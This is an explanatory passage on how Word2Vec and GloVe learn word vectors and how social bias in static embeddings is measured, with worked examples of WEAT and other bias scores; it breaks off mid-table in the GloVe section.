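# Word2Vec, GloVe and FastText: how they differ and what that does to the social bias they encode

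## What is a static word embedding, and how is social bias in one measured?

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, so that a computer can compare words by arithmetic. Three methods for learning these vectors from plain text became standard in the 2010s. A Google team under Tomas Mikolov released Word2Vec in 2013, Stanford University released GloVe in 2014, and researchers at Facebook published FastText in 2017. All three produce static embeddings, which are tables that give each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in. The vectors also reproduce social stereotypes from the text, especially those about gender, and researchers have tried since 2016 to measure how strongly.

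*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) examined a Word2Vec table that Google had trained on news articles, with 3 million words and phrases and 300 numbers for each. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) used a GloVe table of 2.2 million word forms from 840 billion words of web text. The information lies in where the vectors stand relative to each other, and a single number in a vector rarely means anything to a reader.

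### From text to vectors

The usual yardstick for closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products, and the bottom line divides by the product of their lengths. Vectors pointing the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and vectors pointing in opposite directions score −1. In two dimensions, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of exactly 1, although one is twice as long as the other.

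Every method starts from the words that appear near a given word. The context window is the words on either side of a centre word that count as its context. In "the nurse read her notes aloud", a window of two words on each side makes "the", "nurse", "her" and "notes" the context of "read". The co-occurrence count of two words is the number of times one appears in the other's context window across the whole training text.

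Raw counts favour common words, and pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. PMI is the logarithm of how much more often two words co-occur than they would by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ]

Here P(w, c) is the share of all word-context pairs that consist of w and c, P(w) is the share with w as the centre word, and P(c) is the share with c as the context word. Suppose a text yields a million pairs. "Nurse" is the centre word in 1,000 of them, "he" is the context word in 40,000 and "she" in 10,000. By chance, "nurse" would be paired with "he" 40 times and with "she" 10 times. If it is actually paired with each 40 times, its PMI with "he" is log 1, which is 0, and its PMI with "she" is log 4, about 1.4. Some researchers apply PMI directly to text to measure how strongly a descriptive word is associated with a gender or a race, as in *Revisiting Noise in Natural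 Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025).

Two words have a first-order association if they appear near each other, and a second-order association if they appear in similar contexts, even if they rarely appear together. "Nurse" and "midwife", for example, both appear near "ward", "patient" and "shift". The two kinds of association differ greatly for stereotypes, because writers tend not to mention what readers already expect. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" many times more frequent than "male quarterback". Counting neighbouring words would therefore make "nurse" a more male word than "quarterback". Yet in the Google News vectors "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male", which Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute to the second-order associations that training picks up.

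A grid of co-occurrence statistics helps explain why similar contexts lead to similar vectors. It has one row per word and one column per context word, and each cell holds a statistic such as PMI. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) summarises the theory that GloVe and the best-known variant of Word2Vec both, in effect, factorise such a grid. They find a vector for each word and each context word so that the product of the two vectors is close to the number in the corresponding cell. Two words with nearly the same row need nearly the same product with every context vector, so their own vectors must be nearly identical if the context vectors point in enough different directions.

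The method compresses each word's row of co-occurrence counts, which could have millions of cells, into three hundred numbers. That is too few to store every count separately, so it keeps mainly the patterns that many words share. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues cite pilot work on word associations in which raw co-occurrence probabilities gave substantially weaker results than word vectors.

A static embedding gives each word one vector, so "club" has the same vector whether it means a golf club, a nightclub or a sandwich. Models such as BERT and GPT-2 compute contextual embeddings, which give each occurrence of "club" its own vector based on the sentence around it.

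Contextual models have replaced static embeddings in most language technology, but researchers still use static ones. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) tests GloVe and Word2Vec alongside newer models. It also lists uses of bias tests on embeddings in histories of gender and ethnic stereotypes over one or two centuries, and in studies of Wikipedia, clinical notes, legal opinions and court proceedings. The list does not separate static from contextual embeddings, so it is better evidence of where the tests are used than of how many of these researchers still train static vectors.

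### What counts as an encoded bias

Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, describe how stereotypes enter the vectors. People write "man" more often than "woman" near "programmer" or "engineer", and "woman" more often than "man" near "homemaker" or "nurse". A method that learns from co-occurrence picks up this difference. In this literature, an embedding encodes a social bias when a word whose definition doesn't refer to any group lies closer to the words for one group than to the words for another.

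The clause about definitions is needed because "brother" ought to lie nearer to "man" than to "woman", since maleness is part of its meaning. "Nurse" ought to lie equally near to both. As Bolukbasi and colleagues note, the closeness of "nurse" to "woman" is not by itself evidence of bias, because "nurse" is also fairly close to "man", as all three words refer to human beings. Only the difference between the two distances suggests bias.

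A bias in this sense may accurately reflect the world. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took 50 occupation words and compared the strength of each word's association with female terms in GloVe to the percentage of women in that occupation in 2015 United States labour statistics. The correlation was 0.90. They reserve the word "prejudice" for harmful biases, and they argue that only a bias's consequences show whether it is harmful, so no algorithm can identify harmful biases on its own.

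Bolukbasi and colleagues made the problem widely known through analogies. Earlier researchers had found that differences between vectors capture relations between words. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". The same arithmetic on the Google News vectors completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Bolukbasi and colleagues then had a program search for pairs of words whose difference runs most nearly parallel to the difference between "she" and "he". The program considered only pairs whose vectors lay within 60 degrees of each other, so that the words had related meanings. Ten crowd workers in the United States judged each of 150 pairs. At least five of the ten saw a gender stereotype in 29 of the pairs, including "sewing–carpentry" and "nurse–surgeon".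 For 72 pairs, such as "queen–king", at least five found the contrast appropriate. Because the search returns the most strongly gendered pairs it can find, these results show that stereotypes are among the strongest gender contrasts in the embedding, but not how common they are across the whole vocabulary.

A single pair of words such as "she" and "he" does not measure gender reliably, because gendered words have other uses. "Man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and one can "grandfather" a regulation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten such pairs and subtracted one vector from the other in each. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most. One line accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences, and they called it the gender direction. Projecting a word's vector onto this line measures how far the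 vector extends along it, which gives one number for how female or male the word is.

They tested the idea on occupations, using the simpler axis from "he" to "she". "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the male end. Positions on the axis correlated moderately (0.51) with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is, so the axis captures something people recognise as a stereotype, along with a good deal that they do not.

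Gender can also affect the distance between two gender-neutral words, which Bolukbasi and colleagues call indirect bias. In the Google News vectors, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football". Removing the gender direction from the vectors for "receptionist" and "softball" reduced their similarity by 67%.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

The most widely used measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), is adapted from psychology's Implicit Association Test. In the original test, people sort words as fast as they can, and they are quicker when a pairing seems natural to them, such as flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, draft 2016, published in *Science* 2017) introduced WEAT, which replaces reaction time with the cosine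 similarity between word vectors and takes most of its word lists from the psychologists.

WEAT needs four lists: two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. In the best-known gender test, X holds eight male names (John, Paul, Mike and so on) and Y eight female names (Amy, Joan, Lisa). A holds career words such as "salary" and "office", and B holds family words such as "home" and "wedding". Each target word w first gets an association score:

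s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over all a in A − average of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive score means that the name lies closer to the career words. The effect size then compares the two groups of names:

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y)

A permutation test gives the p-value. It subtracts the sum of the scores in Y from the sum of the scores in X, then pools all the target words and repeats the calculation for every possible split into two equal groups. The p-value is the share of those splits that give a larger result than the actual one. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues write that the test shuffles the attribute words, but their formula shuffles the target words, and Lauscher and Glavaš restate the test in that form.

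On the GloVe vectors, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found an effect size of 1.81 for the association of names with career and family words, with a p-value below 0.001. With male and female terms as the attributes, mathematics words against arts words gave 1.06, and science words against arts words gave 1.24. Flowers and insects, a harmless bias, gave 1.50. Among 38,797 people who took the psychologists' career test online, the effect size was 0.72. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn that the human and vector figures have different meanings, because the human test measures variation among people and WEAT measures variation among words, so the figures don't show that the vectors are more than twice as biased as the people.

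Suppose two male names have association scores of 0.10 and 0.06, and two female names have scores of −0.04 and −0.08. The group averages are 0.08 and −0.06, so the gap between them is 0.14. The average of all four scores is 0.01, and the scores differ from it by 0.09, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.09. The mean of the squared differences is 0.0053, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.073. Dividing 0.14 by 0.073 gives an effect size of 1.92.

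This calculation uses the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squares by the number of words, here four. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) defines WEAT with the sample standard deviation, which divides by one fewer and lowers the score for the same four names to 1.67. With eight names on each side, the two versions differ by about 3%, which is still enough to make close scores from different papers hard to compare.

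The permutation test on four names provides almost no evidence. Four names can be split into two labelled pairs in six ways. None of these gives a larger test statistic than the actual split, so the formula returns a p-value of 0, even though a random labelling would produce the actual split one time in six. With eight names on each side, there are 12,870 possible splits, so a small p-value provides some evidence.

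### What the effect size misses

Dividing every score in the example by ten gives the male names scores of 0.010 and 0.006, and the female names −0.004 and −0.008. The gap falls to 0.014 and the standard deviation to 0.0073, so the effect size is still 1.92. The p-value is also unchanged. WEAT measures how consistently the two groups separate rather than how far apart they are, so an embedding in which names lean very slightly towards career or family words can get the same result as one in which they lean ten times as far.

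The reverse can also happen. If the male names score 0.30 and 0.02 and the female names score 0.02 and −0.26, the gap between the averages doubles to 0.28, but the effect size drops to 1.41 because the scores within each group vary much more.

The ceiling of 2 follows from the same arithmetic. When the groups are of equal size, the variance of all the scores together equals the average variance within the groups, v, plus the square of half the gap, g, between the group averages. The effect size is therefore

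d = g / √(v + g²/4)

If every name in a group has the same score, v is 0 and the formula reduces to g divided by g/2, which is 2. Any variation within the groups makes the result smaller than 2. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) prove the bounds of −2 and 2 in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*. They add that a change in the spread of the scores can shift the effect size without making the groups any easier or harder to tell apart.

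The scale is also compressed near the top. An effect size of 1.8 puts the group averages about 4.1 within-group standard deviations apart, and 1.9 puts them about 6.1 apart. Psychologists conventionally call an effect size of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and Ono and colleagues repeat these labels for WEAT. The labels help somewhat at the low end, but many published gender results are well above 1, where a difference of 0.1 can represent very different changes in the gap between the group averages.

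With one word in each target set, v is always 0 and the effect size is always 2 or −2. Ethayarajh and colleagues used this to criticize the test. They found "door" more male than "curtain", with an effect size of 2.0, when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine". When the attribute words were "woman" and "man", "door" came out more female, again at 2.0. When they compared "dog" and "cat", the difference in association was only 0.001, but the effect size was still 2.0. They report p-values of 0 for all three results, but the formula can return only 0 or 0.5 here because two words can be split between the target sets in only two ways. The standard lists are longer, with at least six words each, but the example shows that a tiny difference in association can produce a large effect size.

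An effect size near zero doesn't rule out bias either. If two occupations in X score 0.10 and −0.10, and two in Y also score 0.10 and −0.10, the group averages are equal and the effect size is 0, even though every word leans towards a gender. Schröder and colleagues prove more generally that WEAT detects only the stereotype its two target lists express, and that other biases among the same words can cancel out.

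Could one compare embeddings by their raw association scores instead? Schröder and colleagues show what goes wrong. Scale all the attribute vectors to length 1 and call their averages ā and b̄. The association score then equals

s(w, A, B) = cos(w, ā − b̄) × ‖ā − b̄‖

When the attributes are male and female words, ā − b̄ is roughly a gender direction, so WEAT is closely related to the projection method of Bolukbasi and colleagues. The second factor, the length of ā − b̄, differs between embeddings. An embedding that places male and female words further apart allows larger scores for every other word. The raw score therefore measures the size of a bias, but in units that change with the embedding. The effect size has the same range in every embedding but doesn't preserve that size. A careful comparison of Word2Vec, GloVe and FastText would report both the raw score and the effect size.

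Cosine similarity is also distorted when the vectors crowd into one part of the space. Ono and colleagues drew vectors at random from a 100-dimensional GloVe table and found an average cosine of 0.19, whereas evenly spread vectors would average about 0. They ran ten WEAT tests on seven models. After they applied a correction that evens out the spread, more than 30% of the 70 results gained or lost statistical significance, and some effect sizes rose while others fell. Only two of the seven models were static, so that percentage may not hold for static embeddings alone.

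WEAT's inventors wanted to show that biases known from psychology exist in word vectors at all. Other researchers later used its effect size to predict how biased an embedding is, a use that *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) says came about "via a somewhat muddy logical journey". Like every score in this section, WEAT is an intrinsic measure, which means it depends only on the vectors and not on how anyone uses them.

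### Other bias scores

Several other measures appear in comparisons of the three methods, and a higher number does not always mean more bias.

Direct Bias, from Bolukbasi and colleagues, takes the absolute cosine between the gender direction and each word in a list that ought to be neutral, raises it to a power c that sets how strict the measure is, and averages the results. Scores run from 0 (no bias) to 1 (the most bias). With c set to 1, the score for 327 occupations in the Google News vectors was 0.08, which Bolukbasi and colleagues read as a substantial gender component in many of the words. Two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05, so the excess over chance is modest. Because the measure uses absolute values, it also doesn't show which gender a word leans towards. Schröder and colleagues add that the gender direction can miss how individual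 word pairs differ, in which case Direct Bias may be 0 for a word that clearly favours one group.

The relational inner product association (RIPA) projects a word's vector onto the gender direction without first scaling the vector to length 1. The sign of the result indicates which gender the word is associated with, and its distance from zero indicates how strongly. Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed RIPA as a replacement for WEAT, partly because a word's RIPA in an embedding can be compared with the value predicted from co-occurrences in the training text.

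*Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (Dev and Phillips, 2019) presents the Embedding Coherence Test, which averages the vectors of a set of male words and of a set of female words, ranks a list of professions by similarity to each average, and computes the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means less bias. A score of 1 means the professions rank in the same order for both genders. Dev and Phillips obtained 0.80 for GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. The test compares only ranks, so it cannot detect that a profession is much closer to the male words if its rank is the same on both lists.

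*A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings* (Sweeney and Najafian, 2019) introduced Relative Negative Sentiment Bias. This method trains a classifier to tell positive from negative words by their vectors, then uses it to predict how negative the words for different social groups are. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, of the predicted negativity across these words from a perfectly even spread. A score of 0 means no bias, and higher scores mean more bias. A stereotype without a negative tone, such as the link between women and the arts, may not affect the score.

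*Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced SemBias, a dataset of 440 questions. Each question has four word pairs: one that differs in gender by definition ("waiter–waitress"), one that reflects a stereotype ("doctor–nurse") and two unrelated to gender ("cup–lid"). The embedding's answer is the pair whose vector difference is closest to "he" minus "she". An embedding is less biased the more often its answer is the definitional pair and the less often it is the stereotyped one. For GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, the answer was the definitional pair 80.2% of the time and the stereotyped pair 10.9% of the time. The questions combine only 22 definitional pairs with 20 stereotyped ones, so a few unusual pairs can change the percentages considerably. *On the Generalization of Projection-Based Gender Debiasing in Word Embedding* (Fersini, Candelieri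 and Pastore, 2023) reports SemBias results for Word2Vec, FastText and GloVe under the name Bias Analogy Test.

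## How does Word2Vec learn its vectors?

Word2Vec learns its vectors as a by-product of a prediction task. The program reads a text, predicts words from their neighbours, and after each prediction adjusts a few vectors so that the same prediction would be slightly better next time. Only the vectors are needed afterwards. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced two versions of the task, continuous bag-of-words (CBOW) and skip-gram. Earlier neural networks for predicting words had a hidden layer, an extra stage of calculation between input and output, which made training slow. Mikolov and colleagues removed it, making the model cruder but fast enough to train on billions of words.

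### Two ways to predict

In the sentence "she works as a nurse", with "nurse" as the centre word and a window of four words on each side, the context is "she", "works", "as" and "a". CBOW averages the vectors of these four words and predicts "nurse" from the average. Skip-gram instead uses the vector for "nurse" to predict each context word separately, which gives four training pairs: nurse–she, nurse–works, nurse–as and nurse–a. Both versions ignore word order within the window.

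CBOW is faster than skip-gram because it averages the context words and makes one prediction per position instead of several, but averaging loses detail about the context. Rong (2014), in *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained*, derives the corrections that follow each prediction and shows that in CBOW every context word receives an equal share of the same correction. "She" and "a" therefore move in the same direction by the same amount, although "she" is far more informative about nurses. In skip-gram, each word pair produces its own correction. The documentation for Google's *word2vec* software recommends skip-gram for infrequent words and CBOW for speed, with a window of about 10 for skip-gram and about 5 for CBOW.

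Those window sizes are maximums. At each position the program draws a random whole number between 1 and the maximum and uses that many words on each side. Distant words are therefore used less often, which makes sense because they usually have less to do with the centre word. With a maximum of 5, an adjacent word is always used, but "she", which is four words from "nurse", is used only when the draw is 4 or 5, which happens 40% of the time.

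Each word has two vectors. In skip-gram, the word vector represents it as a centre word and the context vector represents it as a neighbour. Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, offer a reason for keeping them apart. Words rarely appear in their own context, so "dog" should be a poor predictor of "dog". With a single vector per word, that prediction would depend on the product of the vector with itself, which can't be negative and grows with the vector's length. After training, the software normally saves the word vectors and leaves out the context vectors. (For CBOW, it saves the vectors that it averages.)

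### The softmax and why it costs too much

Skip-gram training tries to make the average log probability of the true context words as high as possible:

(1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ log p(wₜ₊ⱼ | wₜ)

T is the number of words in the text, wₜ is the word at position t, and j is a context word's position relative to t, from −m to m, excluding 0. A context word predicted with a probability of 1 adds 0 to the sum, and one predicted with a probability of 0.01 adds −4.6.

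The probability comes from a function called the softmax. Write v_w for the word vector of the centre word w and u_c for the context vector of c. Then

p(c | w) = exp(u_c · v_w) / Σₓ exp(u_x · v_w)

where the sum on the bottom line covers every word x in the vocabulary. The exponential turns each product into a positive number, and the division makes the results add up to 1. If a vocabulary had only three words, and their context vectors gave products of 2, 1 and 0 with v_w, the exponentials would be 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

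The softmax is slow to compute because its denominator sums over every word in the vocabulary. In their second paper of 2013, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues trained on a billion words of news, with a vocabulary of 692,000 words and 300 numbers per vector. For each training pair, a full softmax would need 692,000 dot products, or about 208 million multiplications, and would then adjust all 692,000 context vectors. It would repeat this for several billion pairs, since each word in the text forms pairs with several neighbors.

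One way to avoid this is the hierarchical softmax, which arranges the vocabulary as the leaves of a binary tree. A word's probability is the product of the probabilities of the turns on the path from the root to its leaf. Reaching a word in a balanced tree of 692,000 words takes about 20 turns. Mikolov and colleagues used a Huffman tree, which gives frequent words shorter paths. Words have no context vectors under this scheme, because the output vectors belong to the tree's branching points.

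### Negative sampling

*Distributed Representations* also introduced negative sampling, an alternative that takes less computation. Most comparisons with GloVe and FastText use skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS). Instead of predicting which word in the vocabulary comes next to "nurse", SGNS takes one pair of words at a time and predicts whether it came from the text or was made up by the program.

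Goldberg and Levy derive the method in steps. The probability that a pair is real is

P(real | w, c) = σ(u_c · v_w), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, without a sum over the vocabulary. A product of 0 gives 0.5, a product of 2 gives 0.88, and a product of −2 gives 0.12.

Suppose that training used only the real pairs and made their probabilities as high as possible. It could then succeed without learning anything. If every word vector and every context vector were the same vector, long enough for its product with itself to reach about 40, every pair would get a probability of practically 1. The training therefore needs pairs that ought to score low. For each real pair the program draws k random words, called negative samples or noise words, and treats their pairings with the centre word as false. Since 1 − σ(x) equals σ(−x),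 the quantity to maximise for one real pair is

log σ(u_c · v_w) + Σᵢ log σ(−u_nᵢ · v_w)

where n₁ to n_k are the noise words. The first term rises when the centre word and its true neighbour have a larger product, and the second rises when the centre word and the noise words have smaller ones. Mikolov and colleagues found values of k between 5 and 20 useful for small training texts, and between 2 and 5 enough for large ones. With k at 5, a training pair needs six products instead of 692,000.

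This objective differs from the softmax and does not approximate it. A related method, noise contrastive estimation, does approximate the softmax, but it needs the exact probability of drawing each noise word. Mikolov and colleagues dropped that requirement because they wanted good vectors and did not need accurate probabilities.

The program has to draw the noise words from some distribution. Drawing in proportion to each word's count in the text would return mostly words like "the", and drawing every word equally often would return mostly rare ones. Mikolov and colleagues settled on a compromise:

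P_noise(w) = count(w)^(3/4) / Σₓ count(x)^(3/4)

Raising word frequencies to the 3/4 power flattens the differences between them, so a word that is 10,000 times rarer than another is drawn as noise only 1,000 times less often. This choice rests on trial and error. In "Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality", it clearly beat both unmodified frequencies and a uniform distribution on every task tried.

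The program doesn't check whether a noise word is a plausible neighbour. "He" is common, so it often comes up as noise for "nurse", even though the two appear together in some sentences. Each such draw lowers the product of their vectors, and each real pairing raises it. The product, like PMI, ends up high only if real pairings are frequent compared with random ones. The survey *From Word to Sense Embeddings* (2018) cites a 2014 proof of this link between skip-gram and PMI.

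### One training step in numbers

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers each. The centre word is "nurse", the true context word is "she", and the program draws one noise word, "granite". Before the step, the vectors are:

- "nurse" (word vector): (1.0, 0.5)
- "she" (context vector): (0.4, 0.2)
- "granite" (context vector): (0.6, −0.2)

The dot product of "nurse" and "she" is 1.0 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The dot product of "nurse" and "granite" is 0.6 − 0.1, also 0.5. The model therefore gives both pairs the same probability of being real, σ(0.5) = 0.62. The right answers are 1 for "she" and 0 for "granite", so the errors are 0.62 − 1 = −0.38 and 0.62 − 0 = 0.62.

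Rong gives the rule for the correction. Each context vector changes by minus the learning rate, times its error, times the word vector. The learning rate sets the size of the steps. Mikolov and colleagues started theirs at 0.025, but 0.1 makes the movement easier to see:

- "she" becomes (0.4, 0.2) + 0.1 × 0.38 × (1.0, 0.5) = (0.438, 0.219)
- "granite" becomes (0.6, −0.2) − 0.1 × 0.62 × (1.0, 0.5) = (0.538, −0.231)

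The word vector for "nurse" moves too, towards the old context vector of "she" and away from that of "granite". Each move is proportional to the error for that pair. The vector becomes (0.978, 0.520). Its product with "she" has risen from 0.50 to 0.54, and its product with "granite" has fallen from 0.50 to 0.41. "Towards" and "away" here describe changes in the product of two vectors, not in the straight-line distance between them.

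The size of the error also determines how far the vectors move. Once "nurse" and "she" have a dot product of 4, the probability is 0.98 and the error only −0.02, so further real pairs barely move the vectors. If "she" were then drawn as a noise word for "nurse", the error would be 0.98 and the vectors would move much further, in the opposite direction. Rong compares the process to strings that pull each vector back and forth between its neighbours until the positions settle.

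The word vector for "she" did not move. This matters for measuring bias because WEAT and the gender direction compare saved vectors, which in skip-gram are the word vectors. The sentence draws the word vector of "nurse" closer to the context vector of "she", but the objective does not directly reward a large dot product between the word vectors of "nurse" and "she". Those two become similar when training pulls both towards the same context vectors, such as those of "her", "works" and "hospital". Bolukbasi and colleagues use this second-order association to explain why "nurse" is close to "female".

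Goldberg and Levy wrote in early 2014 that they "don't really know" why the method produces good vectors. They call the explanation based on shared contexts "very hand-wavy".

### Subsampling, "he" and "she"

Very frequent words fill most context windows and carry little information. Nearly every noun occurs near "the", so the pair France–the teaches the model much less than France–Paris. *Distributed Representations* therefore added subsampling, which deletes some occurrences of frequent words at random before training. The probability of deleting any one occurrence of a word w is

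P(delete w) = 1 − √(t / f(w))

where f(w) is the word's share of the whole text and t is a threshold, typically about 0.00001. Words with a share at or below t lose nothing. The chance of surviving is √(t / f), so the expected number of survivors grows with the square root of a word's count. The order of the words by frequency stays the same, but the gaps between them shrink.

Gendered pronouns are among the words this affects most. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings*, counted 11,815,189 occurrences of "he" and 3,517,570 of "she" in an English Wikipedia text of about 1.7 billion words. "He" makes up 0.70% of that text and "she" 0.21%. With t at 0.00001, the formula gives these expected numbers:

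| | "he" | "she" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences in the text | 11.8 million | 3.5 million | 3.4 |
| Chance of surviving | 3.8% | 7.0% | |
| Expected survivors | 448,000 | 245,000 | 1.8 |

Subsampling removes much of the imbalance between the two pronouns, but not the stereotypes. The program deletes "he" regardless of the words around it, so "he" loses about the same share of its pairings with "nurse" as with "engineer", and the contrast between the two occupations remains. But the pronoun counts can still affect bias scores. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022) found that dropping random sentences containing "he" shifts the gender scores of frequent words in skip-gram vectors.

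The noise distribution uses counts from the full text, where "he" is 3.4 times as common as "she". Raising those counts to the power 3/4 makes "he" about 2.5 times as common as "she" among the noise words, but after subsampling it is only 1.8 times as common among the real pairs. "He" therefore receives somewhat more pushes per pull than "she" does. Every centre word draws from the same noise distribution, so this alone would not make "nurse" lean further towards "she" than "engineer" does.

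Deleting words also lets the window reach further, because the program deletes them before it forms the windows, as Goldberg and Levy point out. If "as" and "a" are deleted from "she works as a nurse", "she" stands two words from "nurse" instead of four. With a maximum window of 5, the chance that the two form a pair rises from 40% to 80%, provided that "she" is not deleted. Goldberg and Levy suggest that this brings in more distant but more meaningful neighbours and makes the resulting similarities depend more on topic.

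The released software does not follow the published formula exactly. McCormick (2017), in *Word2Vec Tutorial Part 2*, reads the following rule from Google's code:

P(keep w) = (√(f(w) / s) + 1) × s / f(w)

The default threshold s is 0.001, a hundred times the value typical in the paper, and a word always stays if its result is above 1. At that setting, only words that make up more than about 0.26% of the text lose any occurrences. "She", at 0.21%, keeps all 3.5 million. "He" keeps 52%, or about 6.2 million, so the ratio is again about 1.8. The paper's typical threshold gives the same ratio for this text but leaves hundreds of thousands of pronouns to train on instead of millions. In a text where both pronouns fell below 0.26%, the default rule would not change the original imbalance.

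### The original results

Mikolov and colleagues judged their vectors by analogies. *Efficient Estimation* has a test set of 8,869 questions about meaning, such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?", and 10,675 about grammar, such as "great is to greater as tough is to what?" An answer counted as correct only if the nearest word was exactly the expected one. The search left out the words in the question, which also matters for stereotypes because "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" can then never return "doctor".

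One of the five categories about meaning consisted of male and female pairs such as "brother–sister" and "grandson–granddaughter". To score well on it, a model needs the difference between male and female words to be similar from pair to pair, and this similarity also makes a gender direction possible. Word2Vec's designers were therefore selecting for a consistent representation of gender three years before Bolukbasi and colleagues found occupations arranged along that direction.

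| Version | Numbers per vector | Training words | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 640 | 320 million | 24% | 64% |
| Skip-gram | 640 | 320 million | 55% | 59% |
| CBOW | 1,000 | 6 billion | 57% | 69% |
| Skip-gram | 1,000 | 6 billion | 66% | 65% |

On the smaller text, an earlier recurrent neural network, which processes a sentence one word at a time, scored 9% on meaning and 36% on grammar. These results made Word2Vec well known in 2013. Skip-gram's lead over CBOW on meaning shrank from 31 points to 9 in the larger runs. Those runs used both more text and longer vectors, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the change.

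*Distributed Representations* reused the test to compare training methods for skip-gram. Without subsampling, overall accuracy was 61% with negative sampling (15 noise words) and 47% with the hierarchical softmax. Subsampling left negative sampling at 61% but cut its training time from 97 minutes to 36, and it raised the hierarchical softmax to 55%. On a separate test with phrases such as "Toronto Maple Leafs", the hierarchical softmax overtook negative sampling once subsampling was on, by 47% to 42%, so the inventors' experiments gave no single best configuration.

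The name "Word2Vec" therefore covers several methods, and software defaults often determine which one a researcher uses. Gensim (2018), a Python library Valentini and colleagues used for their Wikipedia vectors, trains CBOW unless the user asks for skip-gram. Its other defaults are 100 numbers per vector, a maximum window of 5, five noise words and a subsampling threshold of 0.001. Two researchers who report "Word2Vec trained on Wikipedia" may have used different prediction tasks and kept very different numbers of pronouns after subsampling.

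## How does GloVe learn its vectors?

GloVe, short for Global Vectors, goes through the text once to build a table of co-occurrence counts, then fits vectors to that table without returning to the text. Word2Vec instead makes a new prediction every time a pair of words comes up, however often that pair has already appeared. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) considered this a poor use of the repetition in a large text. Older methods such as latent semantic analysis, which compresses a table of how often each word occurs in each document, already used global counts but scored badly on analogy questions. Pennington and colleagues wanted to learn from counts while keeping Word2Vec's strength on analogies.

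### Counting the pairs

Each row of the table stands for a centre word and each column for a context word. The usual window covers ten words on each side, and a pair of words d places apart adds 1/d to its count. In "she works as a nurse", the pair nurse–a adds 1, while nurse–she, four places apart, adds 0.25.

Word2Vec also favours nearby words, because it draws its window size at random, but its weighting falls less steeply with distance than GloVe's, according to the formulas in Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*. With a maximum window of ten, Word2Vec uses a word four places away 70% of the time. The adjacent word supplies 34% of the total weight on its side of the window in GloVe, against 18% in Word2Vec before subsampling. Two embeddings with a window of ten can therefore depend on nearby words to quite different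 degrees.

Pennington and colleagues took 85 minutes to do the counting for a text of 6 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks) on a single processor thread. With a vocabulary of 400,000 words, the table has 160 billion cells, but typically 75–95% of such a table's cells are zero, and the program processes only the nonzero cells. One pass over those took 14 minutes on 32 processor cores for vectors of 300 numbers, so the usual 100 passes would take about 23 hours.

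### From probability ratios to vectors

Write X_ik for the count of context word k near centre word i, and X_i for the sum of all counts in row i. Then P_ik = X_ik / X_i is the share of i's context that consists of k. Pennington and colleagues begin their derivation with these shares for "ice" and "steam" in the 6-billion-token text:

| Context word | Share for "ice" | Share for "steam" | Ratio | Log of ratio |
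|---|---|---|---|---|
| solid | 0.00019 | 0.000022 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| gas | 0.000066 | 0.00078 | 0.085 | −2.5 |
| water | 0.0030 | 0.0022 | 1.36 | 0.3 |
| fashion | 0.000017 | 0.000018 | 0.96 | −0.04 |

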